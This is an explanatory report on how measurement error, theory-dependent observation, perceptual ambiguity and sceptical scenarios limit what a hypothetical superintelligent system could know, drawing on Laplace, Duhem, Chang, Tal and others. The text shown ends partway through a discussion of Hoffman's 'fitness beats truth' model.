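# Would the limits of measurement and perception constrain what a superintelligent system could know?

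## What would a system need in order to know everything about the world?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical machine intelligence far beyond that of humans. Writers on advanced AI disagree about how much such a machine could find out. Some assume that enough intelligence would settle nearly any question about the world. Others reply that instruments have error, that perception can mislead, and that some processes cannot be predicted with any amount of computing power. The question involves physics, statistics and the theory of knowledge as much as computer science. The classic statement of the optimistic view is two centuries old.

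### Laplace's demon

In his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that the present state of the universe is the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next. He imagined an intellect that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything that exists, and that can analyse all this data. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers called this intellect Laplace's demon.

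The demon appears in a book about probability because Laplace held that chance reflects human ignorance and is not part of the world. He thought a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's orbit, and that the two differ only in how much people know about them. People need probabilities because they lack the demon's knowledge, and Laplace expected them to remain "infinitely removed" from it.

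Laplace's main example was the comet of 1682, which Edmond Halley recognised as the one observers had seen in 1531 and 1607. Halley predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed this date. The forecast required a record of sightings, a law of gravity and a great deal of arithmetic.

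Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, take the same ingredients and push each to its extreme. They describe any part of the world by a set of possible states and a rule, $\varphi_t$, that turns the state at time zero, $x_0$, into the state at a later time $t$. The demon then has three capacities:

- Computational omniscience: he can calculate $\varphi_t(x)$ for any state and any time, arbitrarily fast.
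- Dynamical omniscience: he can write down the true rule $\varphi_t$.
- Observational omniscience: he can determine the true starting state $x_0$.

With all three, and in a world whose laws leave nothing to chance, he computes the future with certainty. If the world is in fact random, Frigg and colleagues note, he makes perfect probability forecasts instead. (They also give him two apprentices who lack one or two of the capacities.)

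More computing power directly supplies only the first capacity. With unlimited arithmetic but no sightings, Clairaut could have calculated an orbit for every possible comet, but he could not have predicted the date of any comet's return. Someone has to observe where a comet is, because the laws of motion alone do not determine its position tonight. Pure thought cannot identify the true rule either. Gravity could weaken with the square or the cube of distance without mathematical contradiction, and we can only learn which is true from astronomical evidence.

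Reasoning still helps with the other two capacities. A more intelligent astronomer needs fewer sightings, rejects inconsistent theories sooner and designs better telescopes. Reasoning can improve how the astronomer gathers and uses observations, but it cannot replace them.

### What "superintelligent" means here

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power, memory and bandwidth, that still obeys physical laws. The rest of this report uses "superintelligent system" in that sense. The definition comes close to granting computational omniscience, since no finite calculation is too long for such a system. It does not grant the other two capacities, because the system's instruments are physical objects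 and it still has to acquire its theories.

Assuming such a generously capable system is useful because it can work out anything a weaker system can, so any question it can't answer is also beyond every weaker system. But an existing program's failure to forecast something proves nothing about the ideal case, since the failure may come from bad software or too little data.

Heninger and Johnson list three reasons why people assume that a superintelligent system's power would be practically unlimited. First, it would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum possible intelligence. Second, machines already beat people at some tasks. Third, Laplace's picture suggests that the world is predictable in every detail. Only the third reason is about the world. The first two compare machines with people, so on their own they show at most that machines could surpass us, which is a much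 weaker claim than that machines could know everything.

### Knowledge without certainty

The demon's certainty is an odd standard for knowledge, because almost everyone accepts that people know things without meeting it. Fallibilism, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is the view that no belief is ever conclusively justified. Baron Reed's *Certainty* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard account of knowledge that falls short of certainty, in which a person knows something on the basis of some justification, even though the belief could have been false with that same justification. For example, someone who reads in a timetable that the train leaves at nine knows that it does, even though the timetable could have contained a misprint.

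Stephen Hetherington, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, warns against reading the thesis as a claim that all beliefs are in fact false, which is a common mistake about scientific theories. He also lists the ordinary sources of human error, among them misjudged evidence, unreliable senses, bad memory, fallacious reasoning, plain lack of intelligence and clumsy concepts. A superintelligent system would presumably shed several of these. It would not forget, and it would rarely commit a fallacy. But fallibilism in the form that Hetherington defends does not rest on human slips. It holds that however much evidence a thinker adds, and however well the thinker uses it, some possibility of error stays open. (Some philosophers make an exception for mathematics.)

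An interesting limit on what a superintelligent system could know has to concern how good its probabilities could get. Its inability to be certain is a weak objection, because even the claim that the sun is hot isn't certain.

One test of probabilities is calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibrated forecasts can still tell us almost nothing about which days will be rainy. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100 percent and 0 percent and is always right, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the first and 0.25 for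 the second. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) therefore propose that a forecaster should commit to as narrow a range of outcomes as possible, which they call sharpness, while staying calibrated. Laplace's demon is the limiting case, perfectly sharp and never wrong.

Flawless reasoning does not even guarantee good calibration. Dawid proves that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns each outcome before the next forecast must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run, "however strong the evidence against him might be". He is right to find this troubling, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. Under mild conditions, forecasters will actually be calibrated if the hypotheses they consider include the true one. They cannot establish that by checking their reasoning, because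 it depends on whether one of those hypotheses matches the world.

### Two coins

Forecasts can only get so sharp, and the limit differs from question to question. For example, if one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, a sensible forecaster gives heads a 50 percent chance on both before any toss.

After a thousand tosses of each coin, the fair coin's next toss is still 50–50, and it will be after a million. For the other coin, suppose the forecaster starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely. The probability of heads after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses is then $(r+1)/(n+2)$, a formula that Dawid uses as an example. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, that is 701/1,002, or about 70 percent. The error in the estimated bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 10 tosses to 1,000 cuts it tenfold, but the next 1,000 cut it only by a factor of 1.41, according to the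 textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Even a forecaster who knew that the bias was exactly 70 percent, and always bet on heads, would lose three times in ten on average.

Statisticians call ignorance of a coin's bias epistemic uncertainty and the remaining variation in its tosses aleatoric uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) equate epistemic uncertainty with the part that more information can reduce and aleatoric uncertainty with the part that it can't. They write that no additional source of information would help with a coin flip, "except Laplace's demon".

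A coin toss is a mechanical event, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that somebody who knew the coin's full physical state as it left the thumb could predict the result better than chance. The supposedly irreducible uncertainty would then become ordinary ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes practical irreducibility, which holds only relative to a model that leaves out detail, as with a die roll, from fundamental irreducibility, which is part of the physical theory itself. A superintelligent system with good enough cameras might remove much of the practical uncertainty, but it could not reduce the fundamental uncertainty.

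Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows another case where the usual definition fails. His construction amounts to a hidden switch, up or down with equal chance, and two rooms. In the first room, a fair coin lands heads or tails regardless of the switch. In the second, a lamp shows the switch's position. A learner has data only from the first room and must say whether the lamp is on. Even after a billion tosses, the learner has only a 50 percent chance of being right, because the tosses carry no information about the switch, and no amount of intelligence can change that. One look into the second room would give the answer.

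The missing fact is therefore knowable, but no amount of the data on hand reveals it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the kinds of data the learner can collect. He acknowledges that the basic idea is older. The example is deliberately extreme, but the point still holds in somewhat milder versions. If the lamp shows the wrong switch position one time in ten, ten independent readings still remove more than 98 percent of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the switch's position. If the learner's routine data include the second room only one time in a million, the learner needs on the order of a million samples before they help much.

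A sensor that reports only whether two independent fair bits match leaves the probability that each bit is 1 at 50 percent. Yet anyone who has the report and later learns one bit immediately knows the other. Archived data can likewise be useless on its own until someone learns another fact.

Some uncertainty can also be removed by reasoning alone, without new data. Most people don't know the ten-billionth digit of pi, but a computer can calculate it. A superintelligent system has its clearest advantage with this kind of uncertainty. "Irreducible uncertainty" should therefore mean uncertainty that neither further reasoning nor obtainable data would remove. How much uncertainty is irreducible depends in large part on what data a physical system can obtain, which is partly a question for physics.

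### Not omniscient, but how far above us?

Nobody in the debate seriously claims that a superintelligent system would be Laplace's demon. The dispute is about how far human knowledge falls short of the best knowledge possible. One side holds that people extract very little of the information in their data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued this about sensory data. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* suspects that existing records contain enough information to work out, without new experiments, how to do many things no human has ever done, but gives no worked example. The other side holds that even the best possible system could know little about many questions. Heninger and Johnson point to chaotic systems such as the weather, and they think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are also inherently unpredictable.

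A task's headroom is the distance between human performance and the best possible performance. According to Heninger and Johnson, headroom can be small either because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligent system would do it badly. They deny omniscience in their title but question "ample headroom" in their opening paragraph, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

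A proof that no one can answer a question with perfect accuracy does not show how much headroom a system has to improve on people, because that also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and nobody can measure the toss itself, the best possible guesser is right 70 percent of the time. A person who has never seen the coin is right half the time, so the headroom is 20 percentage points. A person who has counted a thousand tosses already guesses heads every time, so the headroom is zero. The ceiling is 70 percent in both cases, and only a system that knew everything about the toss could gain the other 30 points.

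A commenter on the forum copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* raised this objection. The commenter expects that an AI will eventually be able to imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans working together at a hundred times human speed. Such a system would not be omniscient, but it would plainly have ample headroom over any existing group of people. This prediction doesn't prove that such a system will exist, but the example only has to be coherent to show that the inference fails. Heninger and Johnson grant that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample headroom. The commenter accepts that chaos would prevent anyone from forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but adds that nobody should have expected that.

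## Does every measurement depend on theory?

Laplace's demon is given the exact state of the world and the true laws, so it doesn't need to use either to find the other. People have always had to work out both together. An astronomer who infers a comet's position from a spot of light in a telescope relies on optics, which people learned from earlier measurements. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden if its content or reliability depends on theories the observer already assumed. If every observation is theory-laden, a superintelligent system could not first collect the facts and then infer the laws from them. How much that would limit the system depends on how theory affects observation.

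### Noticing, meaning and trust

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic illustration of how measurement depends on theory. A visitor to a laboratory sees a swinging iron bar with a mirror on it that throws a band of light onto a scale. The visitor asks what the physicist is doing, and the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Someone with perfect eyesight but no electrical theory could never get that answer by looking harder. Philosophers usually associate the idea with three later writers, Norwood Russell Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, but Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* quotes the view that Duhem probably had the idea about 50 years before them.

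The idea that measurement depends on theory covers several different claims. One is that theory affects what observers notice. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would record the stone's weight, the height it started from and the time it took to come to rest, while Galileo would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing. A superintelligent system could mostly avoid this problem by filming the pendulum, weighing the stone and working out the rest later, though it would still need some idea of where to point the camera.

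Kuhn also argued that theory affects what an observation report means. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test air by adding a gas to a sample and noting the change in the water level in a tube. Priestley thought the change measured the sample's phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Lavoisier came to think it measured the sample's oxygen. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that both men reported the same water levels. A reading can therefore stay the same even when its interpretation changes completely.

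Trusting a reading also depends on theory. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature relies on claims about how that type of thermometer behaves. If those claims are false, the reading is no evidence of a fever, even if the nurse has never thought about them. Of the ways measurement depends on theory, this one matters most for a superintelligent system, because better attention and clearer definitions don't remove it.

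### Does belief change what people see?

Hanson and Kuhn went further and held that prior knowledge shapes seeing itself. Hanson wrote in 1958 that "observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x." Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) fairly calls that sentence vague. Kuhn's evidence included an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing ordinary cards and described the trick ones correctly only after repeated showings.

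In 1984 the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected, citing the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. People who know that the lines are equal still see one as longer. Fodor concluded that the early stages of vision run without access to most of what a person believes. Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that people who wear inverting lenses gradually adapt to them, so experience can reshape perception. He added that even a visual system closed off from belief would have built-in assumptions, which everyone would share.

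These findings are compatible because a new belief doesn't quickly change how the lines look, but long practice can change perception. Churchland's point about built-in assumptions matters more here because it also applies to machines. Even a camera, which has no beliefs, depends on its designers' many assumptions about light.

Scientists have often dealt with biased observers without settling how vision works. In the 1920s, two laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Any particles would appear as faint flashes on a screen, and assistants in one laboratory reported flashes that assistants in the other did not see. James Chadwick visited the first laboratory and secretly switched between normal conditions and conditions in which no particle could hit the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both,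 which discredited their data.

### Which thermometer is right?

People who rely on instruments instead of their eyes still have to decide which instruments to trust. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, examined this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), using the early history of the thermometer. Lecture notes from NYU set out his argument. Scientists infer a quantity they can't observe directly, $X$, such as temperature, from one they can, $Y$, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. To do this they need a law, $X = f(Y)$. To test the law, they would need to know both $X$ and $Y$ in the same cases, but $X$ is the quantity they are trying to find out. Philosophers call this the coordination problem.

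The notes reproduce readings from three thermometers, all of which read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. The rows show the thermometers' readings when all three were at the same temperature.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of mercury, alcohol and water expands evenly with temperature. Someone with unlimited computing power who had only this table could not work out which column was right.

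One way to check a thermometer was to mix equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and take the mixture to be at 50 degrees. But this assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and testing that assumption requires an accurate thermometer.

Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes how the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in the 1840s without trying to prove that any of them gave the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied something that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of glass around the mercury or the density of the air in an air thermometer. Mercury thermometers made with different glass diverged by more than 5°C, while air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other.

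If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true temperature. Regnault's test assumes that a thing has only one temperature at a time, but this is a much weaker assumption than a law about how mercury expands, and people on every side of the argument already accepted it.

Regnault's test could only eliminate candidates. It could not show that air expands evenly, because all air thermometers might have shared the same distortion and agreed with each other while being wrong. Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is better evidence. In 1837, according to further notes from NYU, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which measures temperature through the electric current across a heated junction of two metals. He got −40.5°C, and six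 alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. He had also checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer, so the methods weren't fully independent, but it would have been a strange coincidence for air, alcohol and an electric current to go wrong in matching ways.

Later in the century, William Thomson used the theory of heat to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Experiments by Thomson and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale in practice, as *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports. So scientists could now check thermometers against a theory of heat that they had developed with the help of thermometers.

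Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. Each step starts from the existing standard and then corrects it. People first accepted thermometers because they roughly matched what felt hot and cold, but they now trust a thermometer over their own skin. For example, a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

How much a measurement depends on theory seems to vary. Some writers think that early thermometry did without theory. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* notes that Galileo measured temperature in 1592 by the contraction of air in a tube, and that Fahrenheit built his mercury thermometer long before anyone understood the conservation of energy. But it also says that precise construction and calibration rely on theories of heat. A thermometer needs very little theory to show whether today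 is hotter than yesterday, but a lot to be accurate to a hundredth of a degree.

### From a reading to a result

The philosopher Eran Tal, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, distinguishes indications from outcomes. An indication is a fact about the instrument, such as the digits on its display, while an outcome is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68 percent. Tal holds that inferring an outcome from an indication requires a model of the whole measurement process, including the instrument, the object and their surroundings.

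For example, a one-metre steel ruler that is accurate at 20°C is about a tenth of a millimetre too long at 30°C, so its readings are slightly too low. A machinist who knows how steel expands can correct for this. Someone who doesn't will get the wrong length from the same reading, and repeating the measurement won't help, because the heat shifts every reading in the same direction.

The corrected length depends on more theory than the uncorrected one, and it is more accurate. Tal argues that this is generally true of physical measurement, because instruments give better results as the models behind them leave out less. For example, metrologists have defined the kilogram since 2019 by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a basic constant of quantum physics, and realising that definition in a laboratory requires a great deal of physics. A superintelligent system that wanted the best possible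 measurements would therefore use more theory than we do.

### Can a reading contradict the theory behind it?

This dependence looks like a problem when scientists test the theory that their instruments assume. Allan Franklin and colleagues gave the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer only works if mercury expands when heated, so the test seems circular. They proposed calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies on changes in pressure rather than expansion.

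A measurement that assumes a theory can still fail to support it, even without a second instrument. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he measured the charge on tiny oil drops, but his measurements could have shown if that assumption was false. Albert Michelson designed an experiment to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. He found no effect, and physicists came to treat his result as evidence that there was no ether.

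Another of Kuhn's examples supports his view better. John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions conflicted with some of the best measurements available at the time. Chemists assumed the law anyway and used it to improve their techniques, which then gave results that fitted it. Kuhn concluded that measurements rarely test a theory alone, and mostly test it against a rival. Millikan's notebooks also show how a favoured theory can affect the data. In 1912 he marked one drop for publication, but then calculated a charge from it that didn't match the others. He wrote "Won't work", left the drop out and never published a reason.

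The hardest cases are those with no independent instrument. The LIGO and Virgo detectors pick up gravitational waves from colliding black holes, and physicists use models based on general relativity to estimate the black holes' masses. They have few other ways of testing relativity in such strong gravity. But they can subtract the predicted wave from the data and check whether only noise remains. They can also check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal give the same masses. A clear failure in either test would count against relativity, even though every number in the analysis depends on it. A pass is weaker evidence, since a wrong theory might fit both parts of the signal equally well.

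### When a prediction fails

Contradicting a theory is different from showing which part of it is wrong. Duhem argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself. If $H$ is the hypothesis and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the assumptions about instruments and conditions, the prediction $O$ follows only from all of them together:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow O$$

If $O$ is false, at least one item in the brackets is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which. Philosophers call this view holism.

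In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, seemed to travel faster than light. The physicists timed them over the roughly 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds before light would have, implying a speed about 25 parts in a million above that of light. The stated uncertainty was only about 10 nanoseconds, and the analysis used more than 15,000 neutrino events, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

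The prediction that the neutrinos would not arrive sooner than light would relied on relativity and on assumptions about the distance between the sites, the synchronisation of clocks in two countries, the delay in every cable and the shape of the pulses that left CERN. The collaboration tested the last of these by repeating the measurement with much shorter pulses. It found the same early arrival, which ruled out the pulse shape as the cause, but any of the other assumptions could still have been wrong.

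An earlier observation also counted against a real effect. In 1987, astronomers detected neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, only hours before its light arrived. If those neutrinos had been 25 parts in a million faster than light, they would have arrived about four years early. But OPERA's neutrinos had more than a thousand times as much energy as the 1987 neutrinos, so a defender of the OPERA result could still have said that the effect appears only at high energies.

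In early 2012, the collaboration announced that it had found two faults. A loosely connected fibre-optic cable delayed the GPS time signal to the detector's main clock by roughly 75 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and recorded the neutrinos' arrival too early. The other fault, in an oscillator that kept time, shifted the result by about 15 nanoseconds in the opposite direction. The early arrival disappeared once the physicists corrected for both. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, also found that the neutrinos travelled no faster than light.

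Most physicists had suspected a mistake all along, and probability theory shows why that was reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist had thought beforehand that there was a one in a million chance that neutrinos were this much faster than light, and a one in a hundred chance that a timing fault of this size had gone unnoticed. If either would have produced the same result, the fault is still 10,000 times more likely after the result comes in. Duhem was right that logic alone can't identify which assumption is wrong, but some answers are still more reasonable than others.

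### What would more intelligence change?

A superintelligent system could list far more assumptions than a human team could and calculate what each of many rival theories predicts. It could then choose the experiment on which the rivals disagree most, and check the result with instruments that share as few assumptions as possible. Physicists already do some of this. Doboszewski and Elder describe how black hole astronomers weaken an assumption, see how much the result changes and widen the error bars to match. Researchers also add adjustable terms to their equations to stand for alternatives that nobody has worked out yet. Both methods take a lot of computation, so a superintelligent system could apply them much more widely.

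A superintelligent system couldn't have solved the OPERA case from the published numbers alone. It might have ranked a cable fault as the most likely explanation, but someone or something would still have had to check the cable.

A superintelligent system also couldn't get rid of all its assumptions at once. John Norton argues in *Terminal obsession* that scientists can trace the influence of any particular theoretical term on an observation and remove it. This is a good answer to the view that we can't escape our theories. But tracing one term's influence relies on other beliefs about how the observation came about, so being able to remove each assumption doesn't mean we can remove all of them together. A system that assumed nothing about how its sensors respond to the world would have a list of numbers and no reason to think they represented anything.

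Checks with independent instruments can't expose an error that every instrument shares. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher, imagined a force that stretches or shrinks every object in the same proportion when it is moved. Measuring rods would change along with everything they measured, so no experiment could detect the force. Reichenbach concluded that the statement "a measuring rod keeps its length when moved" is a rule we adopt and is neither true nor false. Others might say that it is true or false but nobody can learn which. Either way, a superintelligent system that adopted the "wrong" rule would still predict every experiment correctly, so its ignorance would have no practical effect. Rival theories that agree on past data but disagree about the future would be more of a problem.

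### Instruments that learn

Some people have hoped that machine learning would avoid the problem altogether. In his 2008 essay *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued that scientists with enough data could stop proposing hypotheses and models and just look for correlations. The philosopher Mel Andrews calls this the theory-free ideal and rejects it in *The Devil in the Data* (2023). The basic objection is that people need some understanding of the subject to decide well what to record, how to label it and what kind of model to fit. The data also reflect the assumptions of the people who built and calibrated the instruments that collected them.

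Anderson was right that a program can find a useful pattern that nobody predicted. But the program still relies on a theory, even if nobody has stated it, because after seeing a million examples it can predict the next one only if it gives some similarities more weight than others.

Machine learning systems now work as measuring instruments. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, contrasts them with traditional instruments, whose designers choose a fixed rule for turning a signal into a quantity and justify it with physics. A learned instrument gets its rule from training data, so the choice of data and training goal becomes part of the measurement. Two systems that look identical may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Scientists who use them often can't see the training data or modelling choices, and a confidence score may not show whether uncertainty comes from noise,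 a bad model or an unfamiliar setting.

Žliobaitė describes this as a shift in which measurement and inference are no longer separable. On Tal's account, they were never separable, since even measuring with a steel ruler requires a model of how steel expands. The new difficulty is that the corresponding assumption in a neural network may be spread over millions of numbers, whereas a machinist can look up the correction for steel and dispute it. Žliobaitė says the uncertainty is of a familiar kind and has moved into the instrument.

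Better reasoning might undo some of that. A superintelligent system that could read a network's internal workings might identify and state the network's assumptions, which human users mostly can't do. But it could not recover information that the training data never contained.

Suppose engineers train a network to estimate a furnace's temperature from photographs, using thermocouple readings as the correct answers. Even though nobody gives the network a law of heat or light, it learns any systematic error in the thermocouple. If every training photograph shows the same kind of brick, the network may also give confident wrong answers for a brick that glows differently. Its agreement with the thermocouple isn't independent evidence that the thermocouple is right, because the engineers trained it to agree. To find an error the two share, they would have to measure the furnace in some other way.

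## Can a system tell when its perceptions are wrong?

The furnace network's errors come from its thermocouple, but even an accurate image from a faultless camera doesn't determine what the camera is looking at. A scene viewed from a given place produces one image, but vision has to work backwards from the image to the scene, and many different scenes would have produced the same image. For example, *Perception and Reality* explains that the brightness of a patch is mainly the product of the light falling on it and the share of that light the surface reflects. A white page that reflects 80 percent of a light of 50 units and a grey card that reflects 20 percent of a light of 200 units both send out 40 units, so someone who knows only the 40 can't work out how strong the light is or how much of it the surface reflects.

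Researchers call this an inverse problem. *Perceptual distortions and deceptions* credits the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley with recognising it, and adds that computer vision faces similar problems. Any perceiver therefore needs assumptions about which scenes are likely. People assume, for example, that light comes from overhead and that faces bulge outwards, according to *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children*.

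*Information Is Where You Find It* disputes this standard account and treats perception as a well-posed problem in an animal's natural surroundings. A moving animal gets a stream of images, which rules out many scenes that would fit a single image. But the paper's view also relies on an assumption about the surroundings, which can fail when they are unusual.

### A sensible assumption and a false percept

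People who look at the inside of a mask usually see an ordinary face with the nose sticking out. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* presents this hollow-mask illusion as a case of expectation overriding an object's real shape. Researchers disagree about which expectation is responsible. According to *The turn of the dice*, Richard Gregory attributed the illusion to a lifetime of seeing normal faces, and people see a hollow face as solid more often when it is upright. But most hollow moulds of other objects also look solid, which suggests a general assumption that things bulge outwards.

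Some invented numbers show how a good assumption can produce a false percept. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the faces a viewer meets is hollow. Suppose also that the shading and depth cues now in view turn up in 80 percent of looks at a hollow face and 4 percent of looks at an ordinary one. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{hollow} \mid \text{cues}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.04} \approx 0.02$$

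The cues favour a hollow face by 20 to 1, but the viewer should still be 98 percent sure that the face is ordinary. That answer is right in 98 of every 100 cases where these cues appear. This face is hollow, so the viewer is wrong despite reasoning perfectly.

Real illusions may also come from accurate statistics. *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion* describes how Yang and Purves used a laser range-finder to measure the usual distance to the nearest surface at different angles of elevation. Those distances accounted for a family of illusions.

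More evidence can correct the error. Two more independent cues, each as strong as the first, would raise the probability of a hollow face to about 89 percent. People can't fully use such evidence, because knowing the truth doesn't change what they see, as with the Müller-Lyer lines. A superintelligent system could feed what it learned back into its image processing, or move the camera to get another view.

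### When every input would be the same

Moving the camera helps only if the two possibilities look different from somewhere. In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes imagined a powerful deceiver who gives him every experience of a world that doesn't exist. The modern version is a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that sends it the signals a body would send. The sceptical argument then goes as follows:

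1. If you know that you have hands, you know that you are not a handless brain in a vat.
2. You don't know that you are not a brain in a vat, because if you were one, you would have exactly the same experiences.
3. So you don't know that you have hands.

The argument applies to any mind that learns about the world through inputs, including a machine. Let $E$ be everything the system has ever received, $R$ the hypothesis that its world is real and $V$ the hypothesis that it is in a vat. If both make $E$ equally likely, the evidence leaves the odds where they started:

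$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(V \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid V)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(V)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(V)}$$

More intelligence doesn't change this result. Philosophers have replied to the sceptic in several ways, some of which would help a superintelligent system more than others.

G. E. Moore held that he was more certain of having hands than of any premise a sceptic could use against him. The same reasoning would entitle the system to keep its ordinary beliefs, but would give it no way to check them, and a system whose inputs were all simulated could reason the same way.

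Fred Dretske rejected the first premise. In his example, a zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a cleverly painted mule, because there is no reason to suspect a mule. A superintelligent system could know ordinary facts in the same way, as long as deception remained far-fetched. But developers often put AI systems in simulated surroundings, so deception is less far-fetched for them than for a zoo visitor.

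Reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, say that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, whether or not the believer can prove it. A system with working cameras would then know a great deal, and an identical system fed false images would know very little, but neither could tell which of the two it was.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think that it was in one, because its word "vat" would have no connection to real vats. His argument doesn't cover a brain that was recently put in a vat. It may not cover a system trained on human writing either, since the people who wrote about vats had seen them.

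David Chalmers accepts that we might be in a simulation but denies that this would make most of our beliefs false. In his view, a table in a perfect simulation is a real table made of bits. If he is right, a superintelligent system could know about whatever world it was in, though its predictions might be badly wrong if someone planned to switch the simulation off.

Bertrand Russell thought real objects were the simplest explanation of our experiences. His reply is the most useful of these to a system that reasons with probabilities, because it gives a reason to start with high odds on $R$. It is less convincing to a system that knows people build simulations and run systems like it in them.

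### Does evolution favour the truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that ordinary human perception is misleading too. His interface theory compares perceptions to icons on a computer screen. A blue, square icon helps someone open a file, but the file is neither blue nor square. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes such an interface as hiding complexity that doesn't matter to a creature's aims.

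*Building the Observer into the System* (2014) describes simulations by Mark, Marion and Hoffman in which two kinds of agent competed for resources. Agents that responded only to payoffs did better than agents that responded to the actual distribution of resources. Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues later published a proof that they called "fitness beats truth". *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) reports that in their model, a "fitness-first" animal always drives a "truth-first" animal to extinction.

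Both animals choose between territories using what they sense, and *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) notes that the model holds fixed both how the world produces sensations and how much each state of the world is worth. The truth-first animal works out the most likely state of each territory, then picks the territory whose most likely state pays best. The fitness-first animal picks the territory with the highest average payoff. These made-up payoffs show how they can disagree:

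| Territory looks | Payoff in likelier state (60%) | Payoff in other state (40%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Red | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |

The truth-first animal compares 5 with 8 and goes to the red territory, while the fitness-first animal compares 11 with 4.8 and goes to the green one.

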